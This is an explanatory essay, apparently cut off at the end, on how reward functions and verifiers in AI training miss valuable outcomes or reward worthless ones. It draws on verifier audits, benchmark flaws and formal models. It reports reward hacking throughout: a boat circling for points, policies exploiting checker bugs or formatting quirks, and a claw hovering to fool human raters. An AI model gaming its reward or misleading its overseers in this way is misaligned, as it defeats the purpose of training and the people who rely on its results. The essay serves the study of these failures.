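# What reward functions miss, what they wrongly reward, and how several evaluators reduce the error

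## The two ways a reward can be wrong

A reward function is a rule, program, model or person that scores what a system does. In reinforcement learning, which trains artificial intelligence by trial and error, the system learns mostly from this score. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent and low-scoring behaviour rarer, so nobody has to show the system how to do the task. Researchers call the system being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do next. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and more recently language models that solve mathematical problems and write software.

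A reward function is a proxy for what its designers value and rarely matches it exactly. It can fail to reward an outcome people wanted, or reward one that nobody wanted.

An experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners shows both errors at once. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the trained boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more, on average, than human players did, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

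Finishing the race earned too little, and circling earned points for as long as the boat continued. Both errors were necessary for the failure. The boat would have had an incentive to finish if finishing had earned more than any amount of circling. Awarding points only once per target would have stopped the circling, but the boat would still have had no particular incentive to cross the line.

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, classes the targets in CoastRunners as shaping rewards, which are small rewards given on the way to a goal to make it easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in a fixed value assigned to the boat's situation. Under that condition, the rewards from a lap that ends where it began add up to zero. The CoastRunners targets did not meet it, because every lap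 of the lagoon increased the score.

### From scores to behaviour

The loop that now trains language models is easy to write down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, set it out as follows. The policy receives a prompt, say a mathematics problem, and writes a group of G responses. A verifier, meaning an evaluator that checks outputs against a reference answer, a test or a formal rule, gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each response with its group:

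A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy generates four responses and the verifier accepts one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then makes the accepted response more probable and the others less probable.

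The formula has no term for whether the accepted response was correct. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one, the arithmetic is the same and the policy moves towards the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

To talk about these mistakes one needs two rewards. The intended reward, written r*, is the score an outcome would get if the reward matched exactly what the designers value. The proxy is the reward they actually use. With yes-or-no scores there are four cases:

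| | Earns reward | Earns no reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuable outcome** | Correct | False negative |
| **Worthless outcome** | False positive | Correct |

Two rates describe how often the proxy goes wrong:

- ρ− = P(no reward | valuable), the share of valuable outcomes that earn nothing
- ρ+ = P(reward | worthless), the share of worthless outcomes that earn reward

The two error rates have different denominators, so when few responses are right, even a low ρ+ can make most rewards wrong. For example, a verifier might reject 10% of right responses (ρ− = 0.10) and reward 5% of wrong ones (ρ+ = 0.05). If only 20 of 1,000 responses to hard problems are right, it rewards 18 right responses and 49 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of the responses that training reinforces are wrong.

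Both rates also depend on what the designers choose to value. Gupta and Joshi usually take r* to be the correctness of the final answer, but they point out that designers could choose otherwise. If designers also value sound reasoning, a right answer that rests on a faulty argument counts as a false positive, and ρ+ rises without any change to the verifier. When a reward is a number of points, as in the boat race, the same two errors are giving too few points for something good and too many for something bad.

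A policy may also learn a goal other than its reward, a separate problem that *Reward Function Design* calls goal misgeneralisation.

### Wrong criterion, wrong reading

False negatives and false positives can each arise in two ways, and the remedies have little in common.

A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key contains "1/2", even though the two are equal. This is a measurement error, because the criterion, equality with the key, is right but the program applies it badly. In a specification error, the criterion itself is wrong or incomplete, so even applying it perfectly would misjudge some outcomes.

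One line of algebra separates them. Let c be the score that a flawless judge would give by following the written criterion. Then

proxy − r* = (proxy − c) + (c − r*)

The term (proxy − c) is measurement error, and (c − r*) is specification error. A more accurate judge moves proxy − c towards zero but leaves c − r* unchanged, because it still judges the same criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure the two parts separately. They trained a small language model on medical questions, each with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Their stronger judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92 per cent of criteria, so measurement error was fairly small. The panel then compared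 the trained model with the original. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it.

The breakdown shows what the rubrics had left out. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while conciseness fell by almost three and factual correctness by nearly one. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 per cent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer that mentions more things scores well on such rubrics.

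The better judge reduced the loss in overall quality to about one point, compared with more than two under a weaker judge. The remaining loss is hard to attribute to misread criteria. The same three models, and no doctors, judged overall quality in both comparisons, and the link between the lopsided rubrics and the worse answers is a correlation. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the list of criteria was more at fault than the judge.

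### Why the list is never finished

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions remain incomplete for the same reasons contracts do, a problem economists and lawyers have studied for decades. Ideally, an employer and a worker would sign a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. The paper's example of an incomplete contract is an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday, for $200. The order looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

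One reason rewards go wrong is that there are too many cases to score individually. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the contract argument for language models, where a complete reward would need the right score for every pair of prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible responses of just 100 fragments, so any usable reward has to extend a short rule or a modest set of examples to cases nobody looked at. Faults are also harder to list than merits. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that a rubric can list the facts and warnings a good answer should contain, but hardly all the ways an answer can mislead.

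Some things people value are hard to score even when everyone can name them. Contract scholars call a condition non-contractible if the enforcer cannot observe it, or cannot verify it at reasonable cost. For example, a grader that must return a score within seconds cannot observe whether medical advice leaves a patient healthier a year later. A designer can leave such a condition out of the reward or substitute something measurable, but the substitute introduces its own errors.

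A reward can also be wrong in cases that nobody had in mind when writing the rule. These errors come from missing information, since designers have made only a limited number of judgements about what they want, and none about many odd cases. Training can query the proxy as often as the computing budget allows, and it treats every score as correct, including scores for cases on which the designers never had an opinion. A more powerful judge can extrapolate from the existing judgements, perhaps very well, but it cannot find out what the designers want where they have not decided.

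Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They explain that human contracts work anyway because law and custom supply implied terms. A court faced with the rotten peas can use those terms to fill in what the parties left unsaid, but nothing comparable fills the gaps in a table of points.

The argument shows that some gap will remain, but not how hard any particular gap is to close. In the boat race, anyone watching could have said that circling a lagoon is not racing, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. Many errors in real rewards are probably of this kind, where somebody had the relevant knowledge but it was never built into the reward. Not every gap does damage, although *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that, over all randomised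 policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can rule out hacking only if one of them is constant.

### Games and proofs

The best objection to all this comes from domains where the rules settle everything. In chess or Go the rulebook assigns a result to every finished game. If the designers want wins and reward wins, ρ+ and ρ− are both zero, at least for games played on the board. (The rulebook has no entry for a move that crashes the opponent's software.)

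This exception doesn't cover all games. Fixed rules remove measurement error, but they remove specification error only when the designers want exactly what the rules score. CoastRunners has fixed rules and counted every target correctly, but the reward still failed because the researchers wanted the agent to race and the rules scored hitting targets.

Machine-checked proof is a stronger case because it applies well beyond games. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its checker accepts a submission only if it proves a statement identical to a trusted copy, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes again when the kernel replays it from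 scratch. The checker's ρ+, measured against the formal statement, is about as close to zero as an evaluator gets.

But someone has to write the formal statement, and how they write it decides what counts as success. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose among rival versions of some statements and reviewed 18 machine-made translations for faithfulness. Where a problem was not well posed, the benchmark uses the candidate question that seemed closest to its "spirit". An earlier AI system had resolved nine formal statements covering seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the result depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

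Defects accumulate when no expert checks every statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in total. Its automated checkers raised 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit to show that verifier error also affects formal proof. The totals are not error rates, because many of the versions are copies of one another, most findings are warnings rather than confirmed faults, and a single collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified findings, largely because its files assert facts as axioms.

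Some translations are wrong because of how Lean defines arithmetic. It defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 = 0, and division so that 2/0 = 0, so a statement can look right and mean something else. Other translations drop part of the question, such as a request to find when an inequality becomes an equality. In one combinatorics problem, the hypotheses contradicted a fact that Lean proves automatically, so no object could satisfy them and any conclusion could be proved from them.

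These faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 problems with proven defects, all unprovable as written, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. A reward based on the faulty versions would have given nothing for work the designers wanted. In another collection, repairing statements that were weaker than the originals lowered the pass rates, because the provers had been earning credit for easier problems. The audit also describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

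Erdős problem 124 shows how hard it can be to locate the source of a fault. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version on its own. In the discussion thread that Nguyễn opened, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the episode a misformalisation. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, traced the fault to Erdős, who had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result. On Tao's account, the translation may have been faithful to a flawed original. In either case, the kernel correctly accepted a proof of an easier problem than the one Erdős had in mind.

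Further checks can catch some of this. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that had passed a back-translation check, in which the Lean text is translated back into ordinary mathematics for a judge to compare with the source. A later review found that the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other. The team responded with a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. This test exposes empty theorems, but not theorems with a definite meaning that differs from the intended one.

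With enough care, a formal statement can be right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They treated these as separate tasks. According to their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), specialists had vetted Mathlib's own wording of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. That wording predates the proof and came from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Machines could check the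 proof, but people had to judge whether the definition meant what Riemann meant.

A reward can therefore be specified completely when it only has to capture whether one well-understood statement is true. Even then, mathematicians want more than truth. The joint statement looks forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the proof, which a proof-checking kernel does not score.

The gap widens when proof checking moves from mathematics to software. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that an AI system rewrote zlib, a standard library for compressing files, in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte at every compression level. It sets no limit on the size of the compressed file, so a compressor that wrapped each file unchanged would satisfy it.

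## Valuable outcomes that earn no reward

A reward built on the zlib theorem would give no credit for making files smaller, which is the purpose of compressing them. Whether this omission does harm depends on what the system has to give up to score higher. If it can score higher and leave everything else as it was, the designers only miss an improvement.

### Attributes the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. The value of a state, U(s), is continuous and increases with each attribute. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which states are possible. C is also continuous and increases with each attribute, so improving any attribute uses some of a shared budget and letting one decline frees some. Each attribute has a minimum value.

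The reward depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those. The system changes the world gradually, always within the limit, and eventually raises the reward as high as the limit allows. The model includes no other assumptions about how the system works.

Theorem 1 shows that if the system's state converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more reward, so it could not yet have reached the maximum.

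This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited losses. For any level of value u, however low, and every incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually brings the true value down to u or below, as long as one of the missing attributes has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than u.

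A fixed exchange rate shows why the condition matters. Suppose the value is A + B, the limit is A + B ≤ 10, and the reward counts only A. The system can raise A indefinitely by lowering B one for one, and the value stays at 10. The set of states worth 10 is unbounded, and therefore not compact, so the incomplete reward need not do harm. Unlimited harm requires trade-offs that get worse as they continue, because each further unit of an attribute either adds less value or uses more of the limit.

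The paper's own example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, which the model expresses as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the reward covers only A and B. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with diversity and well-being high, and raises A and B together:

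| State (A, B, C, D) | Reward (A + B) | Value (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Value at first rises along with the incomplete reward and peaks at 20. After that, the reward keeps rising while the value falls. The tradeoff is worst in the final stretch, where the reward rises by about 0.14 and the value falls by nearly 1.9.

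Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of Theorem 2, but with squares in the constraint, the value falls no lower than 14.1. A negative C or D uses up budget just as a positive one does, so the system gains no reward by going below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if every reduction in C or D frees some budget. If the constraint is instead e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D ≤ 40, the reward A + B can never exceed about 6, but the system can always get slightly closer to 6 by lowering C and D. At C = D = −10 the value is about −14, and at C = D = −100 it is about −194.

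Adding the missing attributes to the reward would help, but only with those that someone can name and score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. One is to limit the system's impact by making it hold every unrewarded attribute constant. Any gain in reward is then an equal gain in value, provided the reward correctly weighs the attributes it covers, but the gain may be zero. From (1, 1, 7, 7), holding C and D at 7 leaves A² + B² ≤ 2. The starting point already reaches that limit, so the rule prevents the improvement as well as the loss.

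The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. The designer rewards whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource, a ratio the paper calls sensitivity. In the example, sensitivity equals 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so the designer should reward A and B. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it is 0.1 for all four, and the designer should stop.

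Combining the remedies works even better. The designer rewards one neglected attribute and one plentiful one, and holds the rest fixed. Rewarding A + C while B and D stay fixed takes the system to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. Then rewarding B + D takes it to (5, 5, 5, 5).

Updating the reward works only if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with how often the designer checks on it. If the system can waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The designer must also observe the attributes that the reward leaves out. In the example, well-being is missing because it is hard to measure, and a designer who cannot tell that it has fallen from 7 to 4 will not know when to change the reward.

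The most questionable assumption is that C rises with every attribute, so that all attributes compete for one resource. Real attributes may not compete. For example, simplifying a program may make it both faster and easier to maintain, so a reward for speed alone would improve maintainability too. If lowering an attribute frees none of the resource, the proof of Theorem 1 no longer applies, and the system has no incentive to lower the attribute or to protect it.

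Part of the answer is that a system eventually reaches the limit of what is possible, after which it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. But the attribute it lowers may not be one the designer left out. Some attributes clearly do compete. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became more complete but much less concise, as expected when both depend on length. The theorems show what happens when attributes compete, but designers have to check in each case whether they do.

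### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Even when a reward covers the right attribute, good work can earn nothing because the evaluator misjudges it. The correctness of a final answer in mathematics is about the simplest attribute to reward. The usual verifier is an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a response, tidies it up and compares it with a reference answer.

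In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false negative. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites in the forms they are supposed to handle. The lowest rate came from one configuration of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. The library's default configuration accepted 79.9 per cent, and the two configurations gave different results on about half of all rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the default configuration's failures, so most of them should be easy to fix. Another of the four checkers never rejected a correct rewrite but returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of them.

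Models do not produce these rewrites at the rates Xin did, so the percentages are not error rates for training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used answers that models had actually written. They sampled problems from four collections used to train models in mathematics and from one covering general science, including physics and finance. OpenAI's model GPT-4o decided which answers were really correct, and it agreed closely with two human annotators. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checker accepted, which equals 1 − ρ−, for responses from one strong model:

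| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98 per cent of the answers these checkers accepted were right, so nearly all their errors were false negatives. Many of the correct answers they rejected were quite ordinary, such as an angle given as 45° where the reference had π/4.

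The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more often in forms the rules mishandle. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern from *Variation in Verification* (2026), in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. Learned evaluators can be strict too. In one test that Gupta and Joshi report, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2 per cent of correct responses and accepted only 2.0 per cent of artificially corrupted ones.

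In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong and had two language models judge them again. Both models marked 38.5 per cent of these responses correct. When the researchers read 200 of those by hand, they disagreed with only one. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

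The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected responses, so it differs from ρ−, the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. The study drew four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted most of the remaining responses, and was right to, it rejected roughly 10 per cent of all correct responses. That is close to the rate Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

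An average can also hide where the errors fall. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models the same school-level problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and scored their answers by exact match with the reference. The checker rejected 64.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 12.2 per cent in English and 7.3 per cent in Chinese. The model often put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, writing <18> for 18, and this accounted for 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections.

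The bias came from how particular models wrote their answers, not from Japanese itself. For the other two models, the checker wrongly rejected answers most often in English, where they tended to wrap answers in formatting marks. When Zhou and colleagues tried the checker on a fixed list of answer variants, its error rates in the three languages were almost identical, so a test on prepared examples would have missed the bias. Exact match is a deliberately crude checker. A checker that compared the numbers would have accepted about 95 per cent of the Japanese answers that exact match rejected.

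### Tests that demand one particular fix

For software, the verifier is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issue reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests from the code change that resolved the report. A model receives the report and the code but not the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent:

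- In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description never requested.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted other faults.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three reported faults. Its description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. These are specification errors, whereas the rejections in mathematics were mostly measurement errors.

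The 59.4 per cent figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose from those o3 kept failing, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI had created this version in 2024 to remove such faults, and three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

Flawed tests can also favour the wrong ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A reward based on such tests would reinforce remembering or guessing the original fix and give nothing for a different fix that worked equally well.

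### What rejections do to training

Under GRPO, a false negative can make a correct response less probable. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the checker accepts only two of those four. The other two correct responses get the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, so training makes them less probable. If the checker rejects all four correct responses, every reward and every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

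Losing a whole group in this way would be rare if rejections were independent. With ρ− at 0.14, the average Huang and colleagues give for mathematics, a checker would reject all four about once in 2,600 such groups. But an awkwardly written reference tends to make every response to the same problem harder to check. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of the correlation.

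Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no responses for 50 per cent of problems, although only 35 per cent actually had no correct response. For about 15 per cent of problems, the policy had therefore found a right answer but could not learn from it. These were hard problems, where right answers are scarce and most useful. The gap narrowed later in training. In an extreme case, Zhou and colleagues logged a run in which the responses within each group received identical rewards at all five recorded steps, so there was no learning signal. This can happen when the evaluator rejects every response or accepts every response.

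Failing to reward correct answers slows learning and sometimes lowers the level that training reaches. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the Hugging Face checker alone, and then again with a language model reviewing the answers the checker rejected. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the checker alone and to 57.3 with the review, and further training did not close the gap. In general science, where the checker missed more than half of the correct answers, the score on a graduate-level test rose from 36.4 to 41.4 with the checker alone and to 45.0 with the review. A model can therefore still learn a good deal from a checker with a very high ρ−, as long as the answers the checker accepts are right.

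Xu and colleagues report corresponding averages of 51.8 per cent with Prime Verifier and 54.5 per cent after repairing its false rejections. Nearly all of that gain came from a new set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. On the three established benchmarks, the average rose only from 49.5 to 49.7 per cent. A second model gained about 1.6 points on those three, so the effect there is small and uneven. The training problems were known to trigger false rejections, which exaggerates the benefit of repair. But Prime Verifier also graded the established benchmarks, so it may have missed some of the improvement there.

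A policy can sometimes avoid rejection by changing how it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately injected errors in their experiments and found that false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder habit, in which models add the typesetting command for a boxed answer because the checker checks for it. Such habits earn reward without making the policy better at mathematics, so some of the rise in reward during training may only reflect a better fit to the checker. A policy can drop a format that the checker rejects, but it cannot so easily avoid rejection when the reference itself is a phrase that the rules cannot parse.

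Xu and colleagues note that designers often leave problems with hard-to-check answers out of both training and evaluation. This avoids false negatives, but the policy then gets no practice on those problems. A model trained on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers scored 53.0 per cent on hard-to-check questions. The same model scored 58.6 per cent when trained on 5,000 problems with hard-to-check answers, even though Prime Verifier wrongly rejected many of its correct responses. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but in this case training on hard-to-check problems worked better despite the less reliable reward.

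## Worthless outcomes that earn reward

A policy earns more reward by avoiding false negatives and producing false positives, so training tends to make false negatives rarer and false positives more common.

A false positive affects training more if the policy can trigger it repeatedly. It is an exploitable error if the policy can learn to trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. For example, if a checker accepts any response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word in every response. A single wrong entry in an answer key has much less effect, because the wrong answer earns reward only on that question.

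### Tests that wrong programs pass

A test suite runs a program on a few chosen inputs, so it misses any bug that those inputs do not trigger. The tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some working solutions and also accept some broken ones. Rajan audited that benchmark and another, R2E-Gym, and found that the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution (cited in Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*).

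The verifier, or checking program, can have bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for them by fuzzing (feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it fails). Ray wrote a buggy and a strict verifier for each of three tasks: arithmetic answers, short programs, and tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software). The strict verifiers accepted no wrong outputs, while the buggy ones accepted 83 per cent of those in arithmetic, 56 per cent in programs and 87 per cent in tool calls.

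Ray designed the wrong answers to get past typical bugs, so these rates do not predict how often a model would earn reward for a mistake. They are more useful for showing which repairs worked. One version of the code verifier, which gave credit for printing the expected text, accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. In arithmetic, the biggest gain came from requiring a marked final answer, because the buggy verifier had accepted the first number anywhere in the response.

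A search can find such bugs without access to the verifier's code. Ray ran one that chose from a fixed pool of response templates and received only the rewards. In arithmetic, it found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 runs, and within four tries in all of them.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, the library that rejected many harmless rewrites in Xin's tests. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the reference value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten, but it could parse only 76 per cent of the test responses, compared with 90 per cent for Math-Verify. The stricter checker rejected no correct answers in this small test, but in training, a checker that can parse fewer formats will probably reject more of them.

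### Words that raise a judge's score

Open-ended writing has no tests to pass, so designers often use a language model or a learned reward model as the judge. These judges can reward surface features. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that a single token (a word or word fragment) can fool a language-model judge. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training, which left the trained models worse.

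OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward intended to encourage that playful style. Nerdy responses were 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared responses to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

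A creature metaphor can be playful, so the reward may have been roughly right about many individual responses. The problem was repetition, because a reward that scores one response at a time gives the hundredth goblin metaphor as much credit as the first.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's creature-filled responses also went into the training data for later models. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

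### A means rewarded as an end

A reward function can also reward a step towards a goal as if the step were the goal, as the one in CoastRunners did with targets. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the outcome.

Their example is a world with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there the agent can move to the goal, where the reward is M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for any number of steps, with a reward of −1 for each.

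Take ε = 1/100 and M = 100. A round trip lasts 102 steps on average, of which 100 are in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Now suppose the designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal and therefore gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1:

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

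The policy that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state for ever, which is the worst possible behaviour in this world. With these numbers, the failure occurs whenever the reward for the intermediate state is above 0.99, which is about 1 per cent of the reward for the goal.

Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of a mixture. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of a state, which includes the future reward it leads to. The proxy conflates the two if, after rescaling, it equals

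(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above zero. However small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the policy that is best under the proxy the worst under the true reward. The danger comes from combining a goal that the agent can reach only rarely with a useful but unrewarding state where it can remain. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem here, because it pays nothing for staying in the intermediate state.

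Designers can make this mistake by hand, but it also arises when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the standard method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour. They consider where each clip is heading as well as the reward in it, but the method assumes that they choose the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so it rewards only prospects.

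Their proof that the outcome is as bad as possible applies only to the three-state world. They expect that learned rewards in practice will mix reward and value less neatly than the formula does.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Human raters can be wrong because they did not see enough. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer.

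*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a rater sees a log of what an agent did, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever log suggests the better outcome on average. In one example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A default installation logs only errors, so a success looks the same as never having tried. A verbose installation also logs success, but it clutters the log, which counts against it.

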